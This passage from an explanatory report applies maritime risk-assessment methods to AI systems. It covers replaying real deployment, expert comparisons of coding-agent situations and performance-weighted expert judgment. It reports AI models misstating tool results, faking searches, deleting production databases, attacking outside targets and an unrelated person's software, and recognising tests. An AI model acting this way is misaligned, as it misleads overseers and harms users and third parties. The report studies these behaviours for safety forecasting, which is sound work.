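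There was also little ice in 1995. Ice normally appears near the tanker lanes on about 40 days a year, and both of the sound's tanker accidents had involved it. The weather data included no readings from the Narrows or Hinchinbrook Entrance, and the escort vessels that took some of the other readings went back to port in the worst storms. Some of the reviewers doubted that better weather data would change the results, while others thought extremes were important for accidents this rare.

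The National Research Council's *Conclusions and General Comments* raises a broader objection, that a simpler analysis would have given results that were "just as robust". The reviewers reasoned that a step-by-step simulation is useful when the speed at which events unfold affects the outcome, and that otherwise analysts can often work with the probabilities directly. They may be right about the overall ranking of accidents, for which a table of how much traffic sails in each kind of weather might have been enough. But such a table probably would not have revealed the congestion after closures or the danger from returning tugs, since both depend on where ships wait and when they move.

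### Replaying real conversations with a new model

An AI operator can usually get better data than the Alaskan team had, because software can log all the circumstances of a task together. The operator can then count the situations an existing system encounters without simulating them. Simulation becomes useful when the operator is about to change something, most often the model, and wants to know how the new version will behave.

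OpenAI does this by replaying real use, much as the San Francisco team replayed recorded ship traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which follows a December 2025 post by three of them on evaluations built from production traffic. They take a random sample of ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details and cut each conversation off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply, and another AI model grades it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies that fail is the predicted rate. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the prediction.

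Replay estimates the first two terms of the maritime formula together. The sampled conversations provide the mix of situations, and the graded replies provide the incident rate. Replay does not estimate the third term, the chance that an incident leads to harm.

The main test was on GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for six of the 20 behaviours.

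| Behaviour | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

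False statements about tools tripled, almost exactly as replay predicted. Replay also predicted that the calculator trick would nearly disappear, but the trick became three times as common, so the forecast was 21 times too low. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases.

It takes much less work to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Replay came closer than this forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but did no better overall on the measure the team had registered in advance. It came closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only 3 of the other 9. The team argues that large changes matter most for a release decision. That seems right, but nobody knows before release which behaviours will change that much,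 so an operator can't choose to trust replay only for those.

The team also made some of these forecasts after release. It registered a first set on 6 March, improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 came out, and registered a revised set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The first set did not beat the old model's rates either.

To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The users' messages came from the same period of use, so any gap between replayed and real rates had to come from the simulation. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

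Changes in use still matter, because misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next. A short sample of traffic could therefore be as unrepresentative as 1995 was in Alaska. The sample also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and all use through OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI says the method couldn't measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages in these experiments, so the rarest failures need other methods.

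Outsiders without access to private conversations can replay public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. Their predictions of real-world failure rates were typically within a factor of about three for ordinary chat. For six kinds of agent-related failure, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the other kinds, so a company that sells a coding agent will need its own logs to predict such failures.

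### Replaying an agent's work

An agent is harder to replay than a chatbot because it acts on other systems. Letting an unreleased model redo old tasks on live systems could cause the damage the operator is trying to predict. OpenAI instead has another AI model simulate the response to each command, using the original session, a copy of the code from that time and a database of past commands and results. To test how realistic this is, Williams and colleagues showed an AI judge a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

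OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a later replay, done shortly before the model's September release. OpenAI ran 54,218 of its own employees' coding tasks through both Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor raised 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 for Sol. Such misbehaviour includes deleting cloud data without asking, which is very close to the invented agent's triggering incident. The Poisson limits for the two counts, about 24 to 48 and 57 to 92, don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

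Astra's rate is about one serious flag per 1,600 tasks. OpenAI cautions that these forecasts describe use by its own staff and do not directly measure safety among customers. The simulation was also less convincing than in the earlier test, since the judge mistook Astra's replayed session for the real one 42.6% of the time.

### Simulated users and sandboxed tasks

OpenAI's chat replay covers only the next reply, so it can't show how the rest of the conversation would have gone. Simulated users can extend the conversation, with an AI model playing the user and responding to whatever the chatbot writes. This method suits the study of harms that build up over many messages. OpenAI uses it to test its models on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. It makes the conversations difficult on purpose and warns that the error rates don't represent average use.

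Such tests estimate how often a model goes wrong in a hard situation, but not how often that situation comes up. Simulated users could supply that figure, but only if their designers matched them to real users, as the Alaskan team matched its simulated arrivals to the Coast Guard's logs.

Tasks run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where an agent can do no outside damage, have the same limitation. In OpenAI's imitation workplaces, with email, web browsers and sales software, Sol caused an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of tests, against 3.4% for Astra. The models were given deliberately ambiguous instructions and ran without the policy that tells them when to ask for confirmation. In the replay of ordinary coding work, Sol's rate of serious flags was 0.135%. The two measures define misbehaviour differently, but an analyst who applied the 18.8% to every task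 in a year would probably vastly overestimate the number of incidents.

Sandboxes are better suited to changing one circumstance at a time. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. This effect is large enough that the definition of a situation should include what the instructions say about internet access.

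None of these methods will reliably cover situations that earlier users never created. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. Staff saw failures that the existing tests had missed, and the company paused access. It concluded that tests should match the mix and length of real tasks, which is hard when a new model takes on longer jobs than any before it.

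### Models that recognise a test

Rates from replays and sandboxes apply to real use only if the model behaves the same way in real use as it does in those tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

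For chat, replaying real conversations seems to remove most of the problem of models recognizing tests. Williams and colleagues showed a separate copy of GPT-5.2 the model's sessions and asked whether each was a test. It classified at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. They also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it thought it was in an alignment test. These appeared in 26.8% of runs on tests for scheming, 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones.

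Replayed coding work is easier to recognise as a test. OpenAI found signs of test awareness in Astra's reasoning on 9.6% of the replayed tasks, against 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI kept only the tasks where neither model showed such signs, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. So the test awareness visible in Astra's reasoning doesn't explain its advantage, though awareness that doesn't appear there might. The AI news publication Transformer noted that Astra verbalises less than its predecessors, so its true rate of test awareness may be higher than 9.6%.

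Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found stated awareness of being tested in 50.6% of its runs of OpenAI's Astra at the highest reasoning setting. Citing this and its limited testing time, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Apollo also concluded little from its preliminary tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because of high test awareness, according to the system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.

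Recognizing a simulation can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. In the UK institute's exercises, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly worked out that the targets are fake, the exercises overstate the real danger. But in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going out of bounds. Because the direction of the bias is unknown, no standard correction is possible. An operator can at least report rates with and without the runs in which the model voiced suspicion, and treat a result with no harmful behavior as weak evidence of safety if suspicion was common.

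### The coding agent's situations

The invented company can divide its 10 million tasks by situation. In this example, a sandbox task runs in an isolated workspace with no live customer data. There are four situations if we ignore backups for now. The task counts come from the company's logs, and the last column assumes one triggering incident per 10,000 tasks in every situation.

| Situation (all figures invented) | Tasks | Triggering incidents |
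|---|---|---|
| Sandbox, with human approval | 6,000,000 | 600 |
| Sandbox, without approval | 3,000,000 | 300 |
| Production, with human approval | 900,000 | 90 |
| Production, without approval | 100,000 | 10 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 1,000 |

The company needs logs that record, for each task, both whether it had production access and whether it ran without approval. If the company knew only that 10% of tasks had production access and 31% ran without approval, multiplying those shares would give 310,000 tasks with both. That is three times the true number, because customers are more likely to require approval on live systems. The company also needs a rule for what counts as production access, much as the ferry study needed one for encounters, because an agent might hold a password to a live database throughout a task and never use it.

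The equal incident rate is only a placeholder. The agent might be more careful on live systems, or it might make more mistakes there because they are messier. Replay could help settle this, but a random sample would work poorly. Of 100,000 tasks chosen at random, only about 1,000 would come from production without approval, and at one incident per 10,000 tasks the company would probably see none. If all 100,000 tasks came from that situation, the company should see about ten incidents. It can then weight each situation's incident rate by that situation's true share of use, which is a form of the stratified sampling that Williams and colleagues propose for rare failures.

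The table can also mislead a company that is planning a new safeguard. Suppose it requires approval for sandbox tasks as well. The number of tasks under review would rise from 6.9 million to 9.9 million, and if each task generates about as many requests as before, the reviewers' workload would grow by 43%. If reviewers approve requests faster to keep up, they will let more destructive commands through in production, where 900,000 tasks depend on their attention. The company would see this effect only by modelling the queue, as with the weather closures in Alaska.

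## Asking experts to compare situations

The invented company now knows roughly how many unauthorised destructive commands its coding agent issued in each situation, but not how likely each command is to destroy data permanently. The Prince William Sound team lacked the same kind of information after its simulation counted the tankers' situations, so it asked mariners.

### Why the team asked for ratios

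Merrick and colleagues report that the mariners all had at least 20 years at sea. Even mariners with that much experience may never have been in a collision, so they have no way of knowing whether a disabled tanker hits another vessel one time in 3,000 or one time in 30,000. They do know from experience that ice makes a disabled tanker harder to handle, and they can use that knowledge to compare situations without estimating a probability.

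One of the team's questions described a large inbound tanker in the central sound whose propulsion had just failed. At least two escort vessels were with it, and a tug with a tow was two to ten miles away. The wind was blowing toward the shore at more than 45 miles an hour, and visibility was over half a mile. One version had floating ice within a mile, and the other had none. The mariner decided which version was more likely to end in a collision, then circled a number from 1 to 9 on that side of the scale. A 1 meant a collision was equally likely in both, and a 9 meant it was nine times as likely in the chosen version.

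Each question changed a single circumstance. The mariners could finish a book of 120 questions in 60 to 90 minutes, or 30 to 45 seconds per question.

AI researchers often ask experts for probabilities directly. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, nine cybersecurity experts estimated the parts of several risk models. One ransomware model required about 50 estimates from each expert, each with a best guess, a range and a rationale. Direct estimates give an absolute level of risk, which comparisons can't do. But they require numbers that Harrald and colleagues thought experts could not supply for rare events. A security specialist who sees attacks every week may have a better basis for such numbers than a captain who has never had a collision.

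### From answers to a formula

To turn the mariners' answers into probabilities, the team assumed that the chance of an accident has this form:

P(accident | incident, situation) = p0 × exp(β·x)

Here x is a list of numbers describing the situation, such as 1 for ice and 0 for no ice. Each circumstance has its own β, which measures how strongly it affects the risk. β·x is the sum of each number in x multiplied by its β. The baseline p0 is the probability of an accident when every number in x is zero. If the β for ice is 1.1, ice multiplies that probability by e^1.1, or about three.

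A mariner's answer is the ratio of two such probabilities, for a left-hand situation L and a right-hand situation R. The baseline p0 appears in both, so it cancels:

P(L) / P(R) = exp(β·(x_L − x_R))

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

ln(ratio) = β·(x_L − x_R) + error

where the error term allows for mariners who disagree or misjudge. The right-hand side is now a plain sum, so the team could estimate every β with ordinary linear regression. When the two situations differ only in ice, this amounts to averaging the logarithms of the answers. If three mariners answered 3, 5 and 9 (invented figures), the average logarithm would be 1.64 and the estimated ratio about 5.1.

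Because p0 cancels, the answers alone cannot determine the absolute level of risk. If every accident in the sound became ten times as likely, the ratios would not change, and neither would a perfectly informed mariner's answers. The level has to come from observed counts, in the anchoring step.

The formula's advantage is that it needs few estimates. *Speaking the Truth in Maritime Risk Assessment* uses the effects of ten factors and six interactions between them to cover every combination of circumstances in the ferry study. The formula can give probabilities above one, which the analyst then has to cap, but this is very unlikely when accidents are rare.

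### What the reviewers criticised

The National Research Council examined the questionnaires in detail and criticized much about them. The team had given the questionnaires, which took up to two hours to complete, to 162 people, including pilots and tanker officers. Six of the questionnaires contained 914 comparisons in total, and the longest had 275. The Council doubted that the mariners took the task seriously, partly because many of the questions required little of their expertise.

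The questions about human error were the weakest. Mariners had to judge which of two situations was more likely to end in an accident after "poor judgment" or "poor communications", without being told what the crew had misjudged or failed to communicate. One mariner might picture a late turn and another a misheard radio call, so they could disagree simply because they had different errors in mind. This seems the most damaging criticism of the questions themselves, because the study attributed about 80% of failures to human error.

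The reviewers also noticed that the answers clustered near "no difference". They suggested that either the circumstances hardly affected the risk or the mariners thought the comparisons were irrelevant. The regression can't separate these explanations. If two-thirds of the mariners believe that ice makes a collision nine times as likely, and the rest circle 1 because they are bored, the estimated ratio drops from 9 to 4.3. Merrick and colleagues put the questions in random order and tested whether the answers were random, but such a test would not necessarily catch someone who circled 1 for every question.

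The mariners could not revise their answers after hearing from colleagues. The reviewers wanted more interaction, so that everyone would understand the questions in the same way. But they also worried that people from a close-knit community would share the same biases, and discussion could make that worse. A reasonable compromise is to ask people privately, let them discuss what the question means, and then ask them privately again. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* borrows from the IDEA protocol, an elicitation procedure that works in roughly this way.

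The National Research Council raised a deeper objection, that "the proposed ratios may not be ratios of probabilities". A mariner who circles 9 may just mean "far more dangerous". The scale came from a method for setting priorities, where a 9 doesn't have to mean nine times as many of anything.

The error depends on how people misuse the scale. Suppose they compress it, circling 2 when the true ratio is 4 and 4 when it is 16. Every estimated β is then half its true value. The model still ranks the situations correctly, but one that is 256 times as risky as another appears only 16 times as risky. Anchoring doesn't correct this, because it multiplies every probability by the same number. If the mariners compressed the scale, that would fit the reviewers' view that the study's rankings were more meaningful than its numbers.

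### How far the team's replies succeed

A journal referee raised a related concern, that mariners in the sound might overrate the danger because they remembered the Exxon Valdez. Merrick and colleagues replied that each question compared two situations and that the memory should affect both similarly, which would reduce the bias.

This is right if the memory raises both probabilities by the same factor, since the factor then cancels just as p0 does. It fails for any circumstance people associate with the accident. The Exxon Valdez had left its lane to avoid ice, so a mariner who remembers this may exaggerate the danger of the situation with ice but not the one without. The mariner's answer to the question about ice would then include the full exaggeration.

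The team also pointed out that the Exxon Valdez type of accident, in which a tanker runs aground under power in Valdez Arm, ranked only tenth of 17 in its results. But that ranking also depends on how often each situation occurs, and there was little ice in 1995, the year the traffic data came from. The low ranking therefore doesn't show that the mariners judged ice correctly.

Merrick and colleagues had some more direct evidence. Where they had both data and expert judgments, the two corresponded well, which they suggested could support the judgments they couldn't check. They gave no figures for this, and the overlap was in triggering incidents such as mechanical failures, which ships' engineers deal with regularly. The engineers' accuracy there is weak evidence that a pilot can judge the chance of a collision after a failure, because almost nobody has seen enough of those collisions to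 learn how likely they are.

The overlap may also be a less independent check than it sounds. According to the National Research Council, the team used data on propulsion failures to set the absolute level of its incident rates. Agreement on how often propulsion fails would therefore be automatic, so the only real test would be agreement on which ships fail more often.

Neither reply deals with the vague error categories or the meaning of the scale. An AI operator can avoid many of these problems by asking fewer questions and describing each one better.

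### Whom to ask about an AI system

Surveys of AI experts tend to recruit people who study AI risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts, who qualified through either two years in a relevant role, such as at an AI lab, think tank or government agency, or at least three substantive research contributions. These criteria make sense for ranking risks to society as a whole, but someone could meet them without ever having restored a database. Jackson and colleagues report a shortage of people who know both AI development and the field where the harm would occur.

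Splitting the harm rate into parts eases this shortage, because no one person has to know everything. Once the coding agent has issued a destructive command, the chance of permanent loss depends on permissions, backups and how quickly somebody notices. Database administrators and on-call engineers, the nearest equivalent to the Alaskan pilots, know a lot about this because people delete the wrong table too. Nobody has long experience of how often a new model issues such commands, so the company should measure that rate by replay where it can.

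Developers who use coding agents every day have relevant experience, but many may have had near misses that they never noticed. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers supervise coding agents, only 20% of the developers logged or audited what the agent did.

### Writing a usable question

The amount of detail a survey asks for matters. The first draft of the expert survey for *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) asked for an estimate of every variable in the risk model, which participants found cumbersome and hard to reason about. The second draft asked for one overall judgment of each scenario, which overloaded participants and hid the reasons for their rankings. Participants had no complaints about a version in between. Asking experts to compare two situations that differ in one circumstance also falls between these extremes, provided that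 the rest of the description is concrete.

Real incidents show which details a question about the coding agent needs. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes three cases in which agents deleted live databases. At DataTalks.Club in February 2026, the agent deleted the automated snapshots along with the database, and the data was recovered only because Amazon's support staff had another snapshot. At PocketOS in April, the backups were on the same storage volume that the agent deleted, and the hosting provider recovered the data from its own copies. In both cases, telling an expert that a backup existed would have been true but misleading, so the question should specify whether the agent can delete the backup.

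"Human approval" is just as ambiguous. *From Delegation to Action Approval* hypothesizes that developers look less closely at each request as the number in a session grows, but leaves testing this to later work. An engineer reviewing the day's first request may be a much better safeguard than one reviewing the fiftieth.

A usable question might read: "A coding agent has just issued a command to delete a customer's orders table, which it had no permission to touch. It holds a password for the live database. The latest backup is a day old, in an account the agent can't reach. In one version, the command runs immediately; in the other, an engineer who has already handled 40 requests that day must approve it first. Suppose that, in the version with approval, 100 such commands led to permanent data loss. How many would you expect to do so if the same total number of commands were issued in the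 version without approval?"

Asking for a count makes it harder for experts to answer with a vague sense of danger, which was the trouble with the nine-point scale. It also removes the ceiling of nine, but not the effect of vivid memories. All three of the publicised deletions hit production databases, so engineers who have read about them may overrate the risk of production access, much as mariners may have overrated the risk of ice.

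### Running both situations instead of asking

Unlike the Alaskan team, an AI operator can often put the system in both situations and count what happens. The UK's AI Security Institute did this after an incident in July 2026. During a hacking test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a software project run by a real person with no connection to the test.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted the model from a saved point just before it submitted the code. They added up to 16 clarifications to the model's summary of its work so far, stating or suggesting that the target was a real, unrelated person. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels, from none to all 16, with simulated tools so that nothing reached the internet. The clarifications did not change how often the model attacked,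 and even with all 16 it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers instead asked the model directly, it said that attacking would harm a real person more often as the number of clarifications increased.

Most people asked to compare those situations would probably have expected the clarifications to make a large difference. The model's own answers would also have misled an analyst, so asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for running it.

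Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), at the same institute, measured many such contrasts at once in *Propensity Inference*. They varied 12 circumstances independently of one another across 11 test environments, collected 628,653 samples from 23 models, and estimated the effect of each circumstance with logistic regression. For rare events, logistic regression is almost the same as the mariners' formula, and it can't produce a probability above one.

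They also checked the results against their own expectations, which makes the study a rough test of expert judgment. Where giving a model a goal, or a conflict with its users' goals, had a large effect, the effect was in the expected direction in 92% of cases. Implying that a human would review the model's actions had a large effect less often, and its direction was much less consistent. An expert's guess about that circumstance would have been worth little. (Implying a review is a weaker safeguard than requiring approval, which can stop a command whatever the model expects.)

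Measured ratios also have a weakness. Early versions of these tests typically produced no misbehaviour, so the researchers changed the tests until some appeared. They warn that the effects may not carry over to ordinary use.

Running both situations can also be far more expensive than asking a dozen engineers to compare them. To measure a fivefold difference in incident rates to within a factor of two, the company needs about ten incidents in the safer situation and 50 in the riskier one. If the safer situation produces one incident per 10,000 tasks, the company must run each situation about 100,000 times.

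Running both situations makes sense when the question is about the model's behaviour and that behaviour is common enough to count. Experts are more useful when the outcome depends on customers' systems and on what people do after the command. The company can also check the experts by measuring a few of the ratios it asked them about.

### The coding agent's risk ratios

Suppose the company asks its database administrators how likely an unauthorised destructive command is to cause permanent loss. On average, they judge that loss is 20 times as likely with production access as in a sandbox, and 5 times as likely without approval as with it. A sandbox still carries some risk because an agent may find a way out. The PocketOS agent was working on a staging task, away from the live system, when it found a token in an unrelated file that let it delete production data.

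In the formula, the β for production access is ln 20, or 3.00, and the β for no approval is ln 5, or 1.61. Adding them gives 4.61, which is ln 100. The four situations therefore have these relative weights:

| Situation (all figures invented) | Triggering incidents | Relative chance of loss per incident |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox, with human approval | 600 | 1 |
| Sandbox, without approval | 300 | 5 |
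| Production, with human approval | 90 | 20 |
| Production, without approval | 10 | 100 |

Even without p0, the weights show where losses are likely to come from. Multiplying each weight by its number of incidents gives 600, 1,500, 1,800 and 1,000. Production without approval has 1% of the incidents but about 20% of the expected losses.

Nobody compared the safest situation with the most dangerous one, so the weight of 100 depends on the formula's assumption that effects multiply, meaning that removing approval raises the risk fivefold wherever the agent is working. That would be true if the two safeguards worked independently. For example, if the sandbox kept 95% of destructive commands away from live data and reviewers stopped 80% of the rest, one destructive command in 100 would get past both.

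The assumption fails if the same feature of a command defeats both safeguards. For example, a command that uses a forgotten token might escape the sandbox and also look harmless to the reviewer. The assumption also fails if reviewers pay more attention when they see that a command will run on a live system.

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) gives a practical reason to expect such interactions. It describes a team whose coding agents ran without approval and could reach production databases. Two of the agents deleted tables there, but the tables were temporary ones the developers had meant to rebuild, and no production data was lost. The paper argues that a record that lists only "approvals disabled" leaves out the access and context that determine whether the setting matters.

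The company can test the assumption by asking about approval twice, once for an agent in a sandbox and once for an agent in production. If both answers are close to 5, multiplying is reasonable. If they are instead 2 and 15, the weights become 1, 2, 20 and 300, and production without approval accounts for half of the expected losses instead of a fifth. The company can account for this by adding a β to the formula that applies only when both circumstances are present, like the six interactions in the ferry analysis.

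With tested backups as a third circumstance, there are eight situations and 12 pairs that differ in one respect. An expert could spend five minutes on each pair and finish in an hour, which is less time than many of the mariners spent on 120 pairs. The company should also check how much the experts disagree before it adds an interaction. If their answers for the sandbox alone range from 1 to 20, the difference between an average of 2 there and 15 in production may reflect which experts the company happened to ask.

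## Weighting experts by how well they have judged before

Suppose one database administrator thinks removing human approval doubles the chance of permanent data loss, and another thinks it multiplies that chance by 20. The invented company needs a single estimate with a range around it, so it has to decide how much weight to give each answer. It could weight both equally, or ask the two to discuss their answers. It could also test them first, on questions whose answers it knows or will soon know, and give more weight to whoever does better. Analysts call this performance weighting, and call the test questions seed questions.

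### Equal weights and discussion

Equal weights take less work, since nobody has to write or sit a test. Analysts can average either the end points of the experts' ranges or their full probability distributions, but averaging the end points works badly. Suppose one expert's 90% range for a probability runs from 1% to 3% and another's from 20% to 40%. Averaging the end points gives a range of 10.5% to 21.5%, which leaves out nearly everything that either expert considers likely. Averaging the distributions keeps both possibilities but gives a much wider range.

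Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, compared averaged end points with averaged distributions in 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015. They tested calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often things happen. The end points failed in 18 studies and the distributions in one.

Discussion among experts can clear up misunderstandings of the question, which averaging their estimates cannot do. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, SaferAI used the IDEA protocol mentioned earlier, had superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting contests) question the experts' reasons, and then gave every expert equal weight. But in a discussion the most confident person can sway everyone else, bringing the estimates closer together without making them any better.

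Experts don't seem to know which of their colleagues' judgment to trust. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six expert panels in which experts' ratings of one another matched years of experience and publication records, but not performance. So a company that asks only its most respected engineers may leave out the people whose judgment is best.

### How the classical model works

Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed the classical model, the main method of performance weighting, in 1988. Analysts have since used it in more than 100 expert panels. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) mention its use during the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat and in civil aviation safety. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) sets out the formulas.

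For every question, an expert gives three numbers, called quantiles. The true value should have a 5% chance of lying below the first, 50% below the second and 95% below the third. The quantiles divide the possible answers into four bins with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Experts use the same form to answer the seed questions and the target questions, which are the ones the analyst needs answered.

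The analyst then counts how many of the true answers to the seed questions fall in each bin. Here are two invented experts with ten seed questions each:

| | Below 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% quantile | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.0001 |

Seven of the ten true answers fell outside B's 90% ranges, so B is badly overconfident. To turn the counts into a score, the analyst calculates

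2N × Σ s_i ln(s_i / p_i)

where N is the number of seed questions, p_i is the expected share of answers in bin i and s_i is the actual share. The result is zero if the shares match exactly, and it grows as they move apart. It comes to 0.89 for A and 21.1 for B. If an expert's probabilities are right, this quantity roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, so the analyst can look up how often luck alone would produce a value at least as large. That probability is the calibration score. A's 0.83 is the best possible with ten questions, because nobody can have half an answer in a bin.

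An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges so wide that they are useless, so Cooke added an information score for narrowness. The analyst picks a background range wide enough to contain every expert's answers, and calculates

Σ p_i ln(p_i / r_i)

where r_i is the share of the background range that lies in bin i. Suppose a question asks how many of 100 backup restores will fail, and the background range is 0 to 100. A answers 10, 30 and 60, which scores 0.41. B answers 28, 30 and 33, which scores 2.40. B's 90% range is a tenth as wide as A's but earns only about six times the information score, because of the logarithm.

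Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores. If these information scores were typical of all ten questions, A's weight would be 0.83 × 0.41 = 0.34 and B's would be 0.0001 × 2.40 = 0.00024, or 0.07% of the total. To match A's weight, B would need an information score of about 3,400, which would require ranges far narrower than any expert could give in practice.

Experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight. Without a cutoff, an expert might gain weight by stating something other than their true beliefs. The analyst tries different cutoffs and keeps the one that gives the best combined forecast on the seed questions. The final estimate for each target question is the weighted average of the remaining experts' distributions.

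Experts like B are common. Of about 320 experts in the 33 studies, only 87 had a calibration score above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. One study asked nine specialists what invasive species had cost the Great Lakes. The specialist with the narrowest ranges had the worst calibration score, less than one in 100 million. The two best-calibrated specialists received all the weight, and their combined forecast had a calibration score of 0.93, compared with 0.04 when all nine were weighted equally. The two methods gave similar median estimates, but equal weighting gave ranges that were 34% wider on average.

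### How much luck is in a score

A's score depends on very few answers. If two of the middle answers had landed just outside A's ranges, one on each side, the counts would be 2, 3, 3 and 2. The score would fall from 0.83 to 0.10, and A's weight would fall by a factor of about eight.

Equally good experts can get very different scores by luck. If two perfectly calibrated experts each answer ten questions and their misses are independent, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that one's calibration score will be more than three times the other's. Luck can also hide overconfidence. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time still has a 38% chance of missing two or fewer questions out of ten, and A missed two.

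Colson and Cooke's *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017) reports that removing one seed question can change an expert's score by a factor of three or more. Their studies used seven to 17 seed questions, most often ten. That is enough to identify an expert as bad as B, but not to rank the good experts reliably.

### Whether performance weighting works

On the seed questions, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. This is weak evidence, because analysts used the same questions to set the weights and to test them. A fair test would compare the forecasts with the true answers to the target questions, but analysts rarely learn those answers. They learned them in only two of 45 earlier studies and in none of the 33.

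Colson and Cooke therefore used cross-validation. They calculated weights from 80% of a study's seed questions, tested the combined forecast on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in 1,000 times if there were no real difference. Their advantage was smaller on the held-out questions, where their combined score (calibration times information) averaged 1.4 times that of equal weights, compared with 3.4 times on the original questions.

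Almost all of that remaining advantage came from narrower ranges. On held-out questions, performance weights gave about twice as much information as equal weights, but scored only about three-quarters as high on calibration. Colson and Cooke consider this loss small, since individual experts' calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. The loss matters more for a harm rate than for many other estimates, because a safety manager would probably prefer a wide range that contains the true rate to a narrow one that may not.

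For central estimates, an analysis of the older studies found that the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weight median in 74% of 75 million test predictions. These predictions reuse the same few dozen studies, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be.

Other researchers have found less benefit from performance weights. Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng later analyzed 40 studies and found no significant difference between the two.

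Cooke objects that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and it lands heads and tails equally often. The experts predicted the tosses equally well, so they deserve equal weight. If one tail is removed, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Removing a head gives the missing head the same 32% chance. Cooke is right about the bias, but the example also shows how much a single observation can change the weights.

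Cooke invented the method and co-wrote the main study in its favour, so more evidence from people with no stake in it would help. The results also vary between panels. In one study of surgical procedures in San Diego, performance weights did worse than equal weights on held-out questions, however the questions were split. Across the 33 studies, the gain from performance weighting was larger when the best expert was well calibrated, and was almost unrelated to the number of seed questions. About a fifth of the panels had no well-calibrated expert for performance weighting to favour.

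Colson and Cooke suggest that an analyst might use equal weights when performance weights fail cross-validation, which seems a sensible rule for the company too. The company could also report the harm rate under both weightings, because a large difference would show how much the result depends on one or two people.

### Different weights for different subjects

An engineer who runs recovery drills may know exactly how often backups fail but have little idea what a failure costs a customer. A single weight for that engineer's estimates on both subjects would be wrong for at least one of them.

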